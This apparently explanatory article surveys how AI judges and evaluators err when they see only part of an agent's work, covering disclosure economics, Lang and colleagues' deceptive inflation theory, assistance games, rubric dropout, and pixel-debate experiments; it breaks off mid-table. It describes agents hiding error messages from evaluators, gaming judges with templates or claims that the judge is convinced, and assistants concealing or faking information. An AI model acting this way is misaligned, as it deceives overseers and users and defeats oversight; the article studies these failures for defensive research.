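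If the seller is silent, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer therefore pays for the lowest number consistent with the statement, and the seller's best reply is to state the true number. This happens even if the seller has no competitors and will never see the buyer again.

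Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesperson who can reveal or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesperson responds by disclosing everything. The result depends on the buyer being able to detect that something is missing, or in effect to check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

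Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k facts, much like a judge that can read only part of a long record. The salesperson then reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst of those reported. If an agent ran ten tests of its code and a sceptical judge can read only three results, the judge treats the other seven as no better than the weakest of the three. This is reasonable if the ten tests were of the same kind, as Milgrom's model assumes, but makes little sense if one checked security and the rest checked formatting.

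In the kettle case, the argument implies that the judge should fail any refund without a payment record. Agents with a successful payment will then show the record, and only those with something to hide will leave it out. Worst-case deletion trained the judge to decide without the record, whereas scepticism makes the judge require it. Requiring the record is clearly better if the agent controls it and honest agents always have it.

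### When honest parties have nothing to show

The argument for full disclosure breaks down when honest parties lack the evidence, as they often do. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is hiding bad news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Buyers therefore value a silent seller's product more highly than one proven to be of low quality, and some information always stays hidden.

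In the refund example, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on the number of honest gaps. Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 payments went through and 100 failed. A server loses some share of the records regardless of their content. Of the records that survive, the agent shows every success and hides every failure. The judge gives all blanks the same verdict, choosing the one that produces the fewest errors.

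| Share of records lost by the server | Successful payments with a blank | Failed payments with a blank | Best verdict on a blank | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | Fail | 9 |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | Fail | 90 |
| 20% | 180 | 100 | Pass | 100 |

When the server loses 1% of records, failing every blank works very well. At 10%, this is still the best policy, but it does little better than passing everything, and all its errors fall on refunds that went through. Above one in nine, most blanks belong to successful refunds, so a judge that weighs both kinds of error equally should pass them all, including the 100 failed refunds. The records then have no value to this judge, even if the server still keeps 80% of them.

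If an undetected failure counts five times as much as a wrongly failed refund, this point moves, and failing blanks remains best until the server loses more than 55% of the records. The judge would still fail genuine refunds whose records were lost. In the 20% row, it would fail 180 genuine refunds to stop 100 false ones.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history, and would be unfair to any group whose files tend to have more gaps. They regard some of this harm as inevitable, because if the evaluator accepted empty files, anyone could get in by submitting one. They also note that withholding is a problem only when some gaps are genuine, since otherwise the evaluator can reject every incomplete file. Developers may therefore gain more from making their logging reliable than from building a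 cleverer judge.

Adding a third verdict, "unresolved", doesn't remove the incentive to hide evidence. An agent with a failed payment gets "violated" if it shows the record and "unresolved" if it doesn't, so the scheme is truthful only if "unresolved" is penalised at least as heavily as "violated". The bounds on the success rate in Gao's scheme remain valid, but a developer who rewards agents based on those verdicts will penalise honest agents here too by being sceptical.

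### From fixed forms to free text

A college can see when one of the two slots in an admissions file is empty, but an agent's written summary of its work has no slots to reveal an omission. Deleting lines from a 20-line record can produce more than a million different versions, even before any rewording. Applying the minimum-cut method would require knowing how often each version occurs among good and bad cases.

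The worst-case deletion is similarly hard to find for a language model. Sorting contributions works for a linear classifier because each feature's effect is independent of the others, but a language model's response to one line depends on the rest. If a record reports the payment error twice, deleting either report may change nothing, while deleting both reverses the verdict. Finding the worst three deletions from 50 sentences by brute force would take 19,600 runs of the judge for one case. Developers of neural networks therefore rely on approximate defences, such as training on masked inputs.

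The truthfulness condition is still useful as a test. A developer can take cases that deserve to fail, delete lines that the judged party could have left out, and check whether the verdict improves. One improvement proves that withholding can help the judged party, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't. The judges that missed more outdated documents when their record had gaps would fail this test. Extreme scepticism would have made them miss fewer, so language models evidently don't judge that way by default.

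Requiring positive evidence is a natural counterpart in text to non-negative weights. If a judge passes a refund only when it finds the payment tool's confirmation, the agent gains nothing by omitting anything, whereas a judge that looks for signs of failure rewards the agent for leaving out the payment error. The clinical pipeline's list of critical facts works the first way, since leaving one out can only hurt the note. The pipeline gets the list from the transcript, which the scribe does not control.

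A judge with a list of required evidence can notice that something is missing only if it is on the list. Suppose the agent refunds the $40 but also sends the customer's home address to an outside company, then shows the payment confirmation and doesn't mention the address. The judge's list has no entry about sharing customer data, so the refund passes. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, shows that full disclosure follows when everyone is aware of all the possibilities but may fail when someone is not. A buyer who has never thought of a defect cannot infer anything from the seller's silence about it.

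Scepticism cannot easily fill this gap. A judge could demand proof that the agent did nothing harmful, but every agent would fail because none can supply evidence against every possible harm. Judges that inspect the files and accounts themselves, like the one Setia and colleagues tested, are more promising because the agent does not select everything they see.

The economic models also rule out lying, which is a strong assumption for an agent that writes its own report. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often claimed to have done complete reviews when they had not. If a sceptical judge accepts such claims as disclosure, agents have a reason to make more of them. Ruling out lying is safer for evidence that the agent can withhold but not alter, such as a payment log signed by the bank.

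Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open what to do when past applicants chose their training files strategically, in response to an earlier classifier. Developers of judges are likely to face this problem, since the agents whose records they collect may already have learned what an earlier judge rewarded.

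## What a policy learns when its evaluator sees only part

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with reward models fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

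People rewarded whatever looked like a grasp on a flat screen, and training made that behaviour more common, so the robot could mislead them without intending to. Training also made the error part of the policy, whereas the error may affect only one answer when a system revises that answer using feedback from a judge that is missing part of its input.

### True return and believed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this kind of failure. A trajectory τ is everything that happens in one run, and its return G(τ) is the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only an observation o(τ), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which trajectories could have produced it. The believed return is the average over those trajectories:

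G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′ | o(τ)) · G(τ′)

In the model, an evaluator comparing two runs prefers the first with probability σ(β · d), where d is the first run's believed return minus the second's, β measures how consistent the evaluator's choices are, and σ is the function from the reward-model loss. Given enough choices, an ordinary reward model therefore learns the believed return, up to a constant. Training then maximises the policy's average believed return, J_obs, although the developer wanted to maximise its average true return, J.

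In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log but a successful one still appears. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose the evaluator sees a log that mentions only the drivers, and assigns a 50% probability to its concealing a failure.

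| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installation succeeded | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA installation failed, error logged | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installation failed, error hidden | Drivers | −5 | −2 |

The first and last rows produce the same log, so both get the average of 1 and −5. The best policy depends on how often the installation works and how suspicious the evaluator is. The next table shows two cases.

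| Policy | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Believed return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but training selects a policy that hides them. In the second, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, because the CUDA installation is very unlikely to work. Training instead selects a policy that tries anyway with full logging, because stopping looks to the evaluator too much like a concealed failure.

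### Two ways to go wrong

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory. The overestimation error is how far the believed return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)  and  E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the best true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average believed return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its average true return are both lower. Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, since the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. The hopeless attempt in the second case is overjustification, since it removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers true return by 3.5 points.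 They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their theorem says that at least one of the two must occur under certain conditions. The same trajectory must always produce the same observation. Training must find a policy with the highest possible believed return, that policy must fall short of the best true return, and the reference policy must fall short of the best believed return. The reason is short enough to give here. For any policy, averaging the two errors gives:

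J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference policy, so E⁺ − E⁻ must have risen. This means that E⁺ rose, E⁻ fell, or both. A rise in E⁺ with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ with a lower J is overjustification.

The theorem shows that the economists' advice to assume the worst of silence works only in some cases. It works in the first case, where raising the evaluator's suspicion above 5/6 makes a silent log score worse than an honest error message, so the agent logs its errors. But Grossman's seller could always prove the number of apples in the box, whereas an agent that rightly stops after the drivers cannot prove that it never tried CUDA. When the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion makes training select the right policy, because the agent hides errors if the evaluator is trusting and makes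 pointless attempts if it is suspicious. A log with an unforgeable entry for every command the agent runs would fix this.

An agent can also learn to do nothing because its evaluator trusts it. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log, which takes a point off because the evaluator has to deal with it. Success is worth 5 points more than skipping NumPy, failure is worth 1 point less, and half of all attempts succeed. The best policy is to attempt the installation without the log, which is worth 2 points on average. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, it values skipping NumPy at 4.5 points, and training selects that policy. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, training selects an attempt with the detailed log,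 which is worth 1.5 points on average.

These results depend on the evaluator's beliefs staying the same while the policy changes. If the evaluator knew that the agent always hid its errors, a log that mentioned only the drivers would indicate a failure, and hiding would score 3 while logging would score 3.5. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge it correctly on average even without seeing anything. Nobody evaluating a new policy has that knowledge, but this suggests that evaluators should learn about a policy's habits as well as its individual runs.

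Lang and colleagues checked the two examples by training small simulated agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The agents switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the theory predicted, with four exceptions, all in the NumPy example. This confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about language models. For that evidence, they cite Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) and Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which they describe as detailed evidence of deceptive behaviour that emerges when evaluators have partial information or limited time. Like the economic models, the theory leaves out agents that make false claims in their reports, because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment.

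### When knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough

An ordinary reward model is fitted to the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs, B, exactly can instead look for a return function that explains the choices given those beliefs. Whether this recovers the true return function depends on which errors in the function would leave every choice unchanged.

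Think of B as a matrix that turns the returns of all trajectories into believed returns for all observations. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each trajectory. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the return up to a constant and any element of this set, which they call the ambiguity:

ker B ∩ im Γ

ker B contains the changes to the returns that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. im Γ contains the changes that some reward on individual states could produce. If zero is the only change in both sets, unlimited feedback determines the true return.

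The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely. A learner could add 100 points to the reward for successes with the command and subtract 100 from the reward for successes without it, and the believed return of that log would still be 11. The evaluator's choices can't rule out these altered rewards. Even a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator might conclude that discarding errors deserves a large reward, and train the agent to do it.

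The NumPy example passes even though the evaluator cannot distinguish a quiet success from a skipped installation, because the value of skipping can be worked out from states that also appear in unambiguous logs. The value of a quiet success can then be calculated. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means success, and values that log at 4.5 points more than a skipped installation, a success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than skipping.

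Lang and colleagues simulated the two examples in two settings each, comparing ordinary training with training that used the evaluator's true beliefs. Ordinary training selected the wrong policy in all four settings. The belief-aware version selected the right one in three, failing only in the CUDA setting with 50% success. The theory did not determine whether it would succeed in the other CUDA setting, and the researchers attributed its success there to luck.

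The method is hard to use outside such examples because people's beliefs differ and nobody has a belief about every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return, but the proof requires the ambiguity to be zero. They also construct a case with nonzero ambiguity in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ordinary training does. They suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that affect the reward. This seems more realistic, but it leaves open how a developer would learn those expectations.

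### When a helpful assistant hides information

The CUDA agent hid its errors because its reward came from the evaluator's opinion. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant that shares the user's goals may not always let the user see everything. In the paper's model, a human and an assistant receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows, and each may see things the other does not.

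Sometimes such an assistant reveals more than the CUDA agent would. Suppose logging is off on a remote machine, and installing CUDA works half the time. The human must decide whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would lose half a point on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only if the installation succeeded, and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, including for errors. Here the log informs a decision whose result matters to both the human and the assistant, whereas the CUDA agent's log only determined a score.

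Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observations when it takes an action that leaves the human with less information than another available action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal carries less information than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing anything else about the situation.

One reason to interfere is that the assistant knows something it cannot tell the human. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them, but only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software. If it cannot send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list so that the human picks one that works. It would not need to do this if it could tell the human which version to choose. Emmons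 and colleagues prove that if the assistant has an unlimited channel to the human, or has no private information, there is always a best joint strategy without such interference.

Whether the shortened list hides anything depends on what the human knows. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. If interference is defined over the assistant's whole policy, there is always a best joint strategy without interference. But this requires the human to know the policy, a demanding condition that would also have protected the evaluator from the CUDA agent.

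An assistant may also interfere with what a user sees to learn what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two machines for a job, and the assistant will have to choose a machine for a later job. The user strongly prefers either machines with graphics processors or machines with ordinary ones, but the assistant does not know which. Both available machines have ordinary processors. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from the user's choice. Most people would call this deception, whatever its purpose. It is unnecessary if the two can communicate, because the user can then state the preference.

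The last reason is that people make mistakes, and it applies even when neither side has private information. A user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which says only which is better. The model assumes that people choose the better option with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in value as they see it. With the summary, d is always 4, and the average result is:

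4 · σ(4) = 3.93

With the manual, d is 1 half the time and 7 the other half:

½ · 1 · σ(1) + ½ · 7 · σ(7) = 3.86

The summary is better because it cuts the error rate from 27% to 2% when the stakes are low, and raises it only from 0.1% to 2% when they are high. This example relies heavily on the formula for human error. Real readers of a long manual may make mistakes for other reasons, such as boredom, which would also favour the summary. But someone who doesn't know that 7 points are at stake might take less care.

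Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human picks one of five products, each with one quality that the human sees and another that the assistant may see. When the assistant knew nothing extra, every product it hid lowered the average result. As the assistant knew more, the best number of products to hide rose, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also keeps the human from using what they know about it. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and in effect made the choice itself.

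This means an evaluator can't treat a gap in the record as proof of bad aims. It also suggests that gaps would be more informative if the agent could attach explanations and recommendations to a complete record, because it would then lose most of its legitimate reasons for leaving things out. Emmons and colleagues warn that communication takes time and may fail, so the benefit has limits. A short summary on top of the full record would solve the problem in the manual example, provided the reader can open the record when the summary looks wrong.

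### Changing what counts at each step

In these examples, the same information is always missing, which gives a policy a stable target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the missing information varies during training with rubrics. A judge marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and a policy can learn a template that satisfies them on every question.

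Their method leaves a random share f of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. With s_k = 1 if the judge marks criterion k as met and 0 otherwise, w_k as its weight, and m_k = 1 if the mask hides it, the reward is:

R(m) = Σ_k (1 − m_k) · w_k · s_k / Σ_k (1 − m_k) · w_k

The policy writes 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. All 16 answers share one mask, because if one answer's reward came from accuracy and another's from layout, the difference between them would partly reflect which criteria were drawn. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

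Yang and colleagues used two judges to check whether the policy was really improving. One was the training judge, GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and the other was a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the same set of the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The researchers trained open Qwen3 models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, and did the same with science questions and ResearchQA.

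Without dropout, the two scores rose together and then separated. On the medical questions with the largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A judge that was too generous by a fixed amount could not produce this pattern. If we treat the stronger judge's score as the true return and the policy at that score's peak as the reference, the later policy fits the definition of deceptive inflation because it looks better and the training judge overrates it more. The experiment does not test the theory directly, because the training judge could read the whole answer but lacked the ability to assess it.

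The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Model size | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

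The largest gains from dropout are 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout twice on the medical data. The other run scored 23.1, slightly below the model trained without dropout, so the whole 3-point gain may be due to chance. The science results are stronger, since dropout scored higher in all six comparisons and the gains at the largest size are more than twice the difference between those two medical runs.

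Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. All three of the largest models peaked near step 200 on ResearchQA. By step 600, the one without dropout had lost 21.5 points, the one with 30% dropout 18.0, and the one with 50% dropout 16.4. Even with 50% dropout, the training judge accepted 88% of the criteria, while the stronger judge accepted 53%. Almost all of the training judge's errors were acceptances of criteria that the stronger judge rejected.

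Repetition in the rubric weakens the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time, so the policy usually gets the reward anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group as a block. Hiding blocks beat ordinary dropout by 1.5 to 2.2 points on ResearchQA and by 0.8 to 2.8 on HealthBench-Hard, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two medical runs. In the first pair of runs at that size, hiding blocks scored lower than hiding single criteria, 25.1 to 26.2.

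### Does a moving gap average out?

An earlier paper on image generation gives a reason to doubt the whole idea. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to explain why image generators still collapsed onto a few similar pictures when researchers randomly switched off more than 95% of the reward model's parameters at each step. Let u be the random draw and r_u(x) the reward it gives to output x. Because the draw does not depend on the output, the policy's expected reward is:

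E_x E_u [ r_u(x) ] = E_x [ r̃(x) ],  where r̃(x) = E_u [ r_u(x) ]

The averaged reward r̃ is as fixed as the original, and a policy can exploit it in the same way.

The objection is even stronger for rubrics, because the reward averaged over masks is close to the original reward. Suppose a rubric has five criteria of equal weight, three on medical content and two on presentation. The first answer meets one content criterion and both presentation criteria, and the second meets all three content criteria and neither presentation criterion. Both score 0.6 on the full rubric. If a mask hides the two presentation criteria, the first answer scores 0.33 and the second scores 1. If it hides the two content criteria that the first answer fails, the scores are reversed. Averaged over the ten ways to hide two criteria, both answers score 0.6 again, so dropout does not increase the average reward for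 the better medical answer.

Yang and colleagues accept that the average barely changes and look for the effect in the noise. Let δ_k be an answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. If the mask hides each criterion independently with probability f, the answer's advantage over its group, before GRPO rescales it, has this mean and variance:

mean = (1 − f) · Σ_k w_k · δ_k  and  variance = f · (1 − f) · Σ_k w_k² · δ_k²

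Two answers can each have an advantage of 3 points on the full rubric, one from a single criterion with a weight of 6 that half the group meets (so δ is 0.5), and the other from three such criteria with a weight of 2 each. With f = 0.5, the mean advantage is 1.5 for both, but the variance is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Noise slows learning in a given direction, so a trick that satisfies one heavy criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement.

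The two arguments are partly about different things. Jena and colleagues describe where training would end if it ran until it reached the maximum, while Yang and colleagues describe what happens before that point, and developers always stop before it. Jena and colleagues also use "reward hacking" to mean the loss of variety, which their proof predicts for any reward with a single best output, even a perfect reward, so their argument does not show that quality must fall.

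Some of the evidence supports Yang and colleagues. The models with and without dropout reached nearly the same reward on the full training rubric, though in different ways, so dropout did not simply slow learning down. When Yang and colleagues compared the largest models at points where the training judge overrated them equally, dropout was ahead by 2.8 points on the medical questions and 1.7 on science. The gap persisted when they extended training to two passes through the data. On science, the late answers from the model without dropout all ran to the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

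The noise explanation is less convincing, and Yang and colleagues present it only as an intuition. Because the masks differ from question to question within a training step, a template that satisfies "well-organized" everywhere will still earn its reward on about half of the questions in a large batch, and the noise from individual questions will largely cancel out. The explanation should therefore work worst for the generic tricks that the method is meant to discourage. GRPO's rescaling is another possible explanation. It divides by the standard deviation, so a mask under which the answers barely differ has as much influence as one under which they differ widely, and the average after rescaling need not match the original reward. An experiment that added the same amount of noise to the reward without hiding any criteria could help distinguish these explanations.

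Hiding criteria at random cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes under every mask. If the judge never sees the error from the payment tool, an agent's false claim to have paid the refund will pass no matter which criteria are hidden. Randomness helps more if it sometimes reveals the missing part. Lang and colleagues mention mixing cheap evaluations based on partial observations with expensive ones based on full observations. The averaging argument applies here too, but the average now includes some evaluations in which the judge sees the error.

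The first CUDA case gives a rough idea of how much inspection this takes. Suppose the evaluator examines the machine itself in a random share q of runs, the agent cannot predict which, and training rewards the average result. Hiding errors then earns 3q + 4.5(1 − q), compared with 3.5 for logging them, so logging scores higher only if the evaluator inspects more than two-thirds of the runs. If the extra penalty for a hidden failure is 4 points instead of 1, inspecting just over one run in nine is enough.

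## Image judges that see only selected evidence

A party that chooses what an evaluator sees can search for evidence that misleads it. Images of digits and clothes are convenient for studying this because researchers know the correct label for each image, control how much of it the judge sees, and can often compute the most misleading selection exactly, which is rarely possible with a language model.

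### The sparse-pixel debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents argue for their answers, and a judge who could not have found the answer alone decides who won. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Models of the time could not hold such a debate in words, so the team, then at OpenAI, ran a version with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset:

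1. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to name a digit from six of its bright pixels, chosen at random, and then froze it. A second judge learned from four pixels.
2. Two agents saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one.
3. The agents took turns revealing one bright pixel each until the judge had six (or four). They could choose pixels but not alter them.
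4. The agent whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

The agents planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring the results with the judge. For each image, the team played the game with the liar defending each of the nine wrong digits, and counted a success only if the honest agent won every time. In a version that was easier for the liar, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

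| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The commitment accounts for much of the gain. It stops the liar from switching to whichever digit the pixels favour, and it lets the honest agent concentrate on pixels that separate the two digits. The judge also compares two digits in the last column instead of ten. When the judge still chose among all ten, debate with six pixels added 15 points instead of almost 30.

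The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rules barred agents from revealing dark pixels. An honest agent could otherwise have disproved an 8 by revealing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

Other researchers later repeated the experiment on 100 images instead of 10,000 and got similar results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the honest agent won somewhat less often. They also trained a new digit classifier without giving it any labels, although the debate judge had learned from labelled images. They updated the classifier towards its own guess whenever that guess won a debate. The classifier became more accurate than the debates, perhaps because some of the debates' errors cancelled out.

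Neither experiment tested a single agent choosing all the pixels, so neither could show that the judge needed the second agent.

### Why random masks are poor preparation

The 2018 judge was trained on randomly selected pixels but then had to judge images from pixels that had been chosen deliberately. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model trained on random masks learns the probability of each class given the visible pixels alone. That estimate is wrong when someone has chosen which pixels to show, because the choice itself is evidence, as with the evasive agent's blank records.

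Suppose a judge must distinguish 1,000 fours from 1,000 nines, and a random mask shows something like a closed loop in 38% of the nines and 2% of the fours. A judge trained on random masks will correctly be 95% confident of a nine when it sees a loop. But an agent that can search thousands of masks may find a mask for each four that shows an apparent loop. If the agent shows a loop for every image, loops no longer help distinguish fours from nines, but the judge will still be 95% confident that each image is a nine.

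### One agent or two against a frozen judge

In 2026, researchers ran a larger version of the pixel experiment that included the missing comparison. They divided images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, into 36 cells each and showed the judge four of them. They also made a "whitened" copy of each dataset, in which every class had the same average image and the same covariances between pixels, so a linear classifier can do no better than chance on it.

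In consultancy, one agent names a class and reveals the four cells that best support it. In debate, an opponent chooses half of the four cells to lower the judge's score for that class. The frozen judge was a small network trained on random masks, and there are only 58,905 ways to show four cells out of 36, so the researchers could compute perfect play.

They also varied how hard the agents optimised, using a method called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the top k instead of always taking the best. If it draws from the top 1% of masks, it can show any particular misleading mask at most 100 times as often as a random selector would. A consultant of this kind names the class with the highest average score over its k best masks:

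claim = argmax_c (1/k) · Σ P_judge(c | x[m]), summed over the k masks m that score highest for class c

The strongest agent, with k = 1, scores each class by the one mask that gets the highest probability from the judge. The weakest, with k at its maximum, averages the judge's probabilities over every mask, so it is in effect a large ensemble of copies of the judge. Suppose that for a handwritten 4, the judge's probabilities average 0.60 for a 4 and 0.25 for a 9, but the best masks reach 0.97 for a 4 and 0.99 for a 9. The weakest agent correctly picks 4, and the strongest picks 9.

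The table shows percentages. The last two columns give how often the first agent named the right class when the agents played perfectly and the debaters took turns, one cell at a time.

| Images | Classifier, whole image | Judge, one random mask | Judge averaged over all masks | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
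| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

As the single agent in consultancy went from its weakest to its strongest, accuracy fell on every dataset, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. Debate stayed within about four points of the averaged judge throughout. At full strength, debate therefore beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. That gap alone would look like strong support for debate.

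The averaged judge's results weaken that conclusion. Even with the debaters' strength set to the best value for each dataset, debate beat the averaged judge by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the first agent away from the rare masks that fool the judge. Choosing evidence at random also avoids those masks.

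Choosing each image's mask to make the judge as confident as possible in the whole-image classifier's answer brought the judge's accuracy within 2.3 points of the classifier's on every dataset, so good evidence was available. But on the whitened clothing images, a false class had an even more convincing mask about half the time. So even when a mask makes this judge very confident in a claim, it is weak evidence that the claim is true.

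On five of the six datasets, the judge's top choice grew more accurate as the consultant became stronger, because the consultant first found clearer cells, and then less accurate as the consultant began to exploit the judge's errors. A developer who tests a judge only against weak agents could see the rise in accuracy but not the later fall. A stronger opponent in debate made the first agent's claims slightly more honest but left the judge with less readable evidence.

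A policy can learn to exploit a text judge in a similar way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained alone against a language-model judge learned tricks such as writing that the judge was already convinced. The paper also found that adding a turn of rebuttal largely made up for weakening the judge.

### Training the judge on chosen evidence

The other way to deal with a judge's errors is to train them away. An on-policy judge learns from the evidence that agents select in response to its own current behaviour. The 2026 researchers trained theirs in a loop:

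1. The agents search for the selection of cells that scores best for them under the current judge.
2. The judge reads the selected cells and gives each class a probability.
3. The training algorithm compares the result with the true label and adjusts the judge's weights θ to make the right class more likely.
4. The agents search again, now against the adjusted judge.

Let s_θ(x) be what the agents show for image x. The judge then minimises this loss, averaged over the images:

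L(θ) = −log P_θ( y | s_θ(x) )

The judge's weights appear twice because they determine both how it interprets the evidence and which evidence it receives. If the agents find a mask that makes a 4 look like a 9, they will keep using it, and the judge will learn to rely on it less. The agents are a search procedure with no weights of their own, so there is no second learner to destabilise training, and the researchers had no stability problems.

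Searching every mask at every step would have been too slow, so the researchers gave each arrangement 1,296 candidate selections per image. The table shows the judge's accuracy when it could also see which class the first agent had claimed. The range covers three sets of rules for the opponent.

| Who chose the four cells | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
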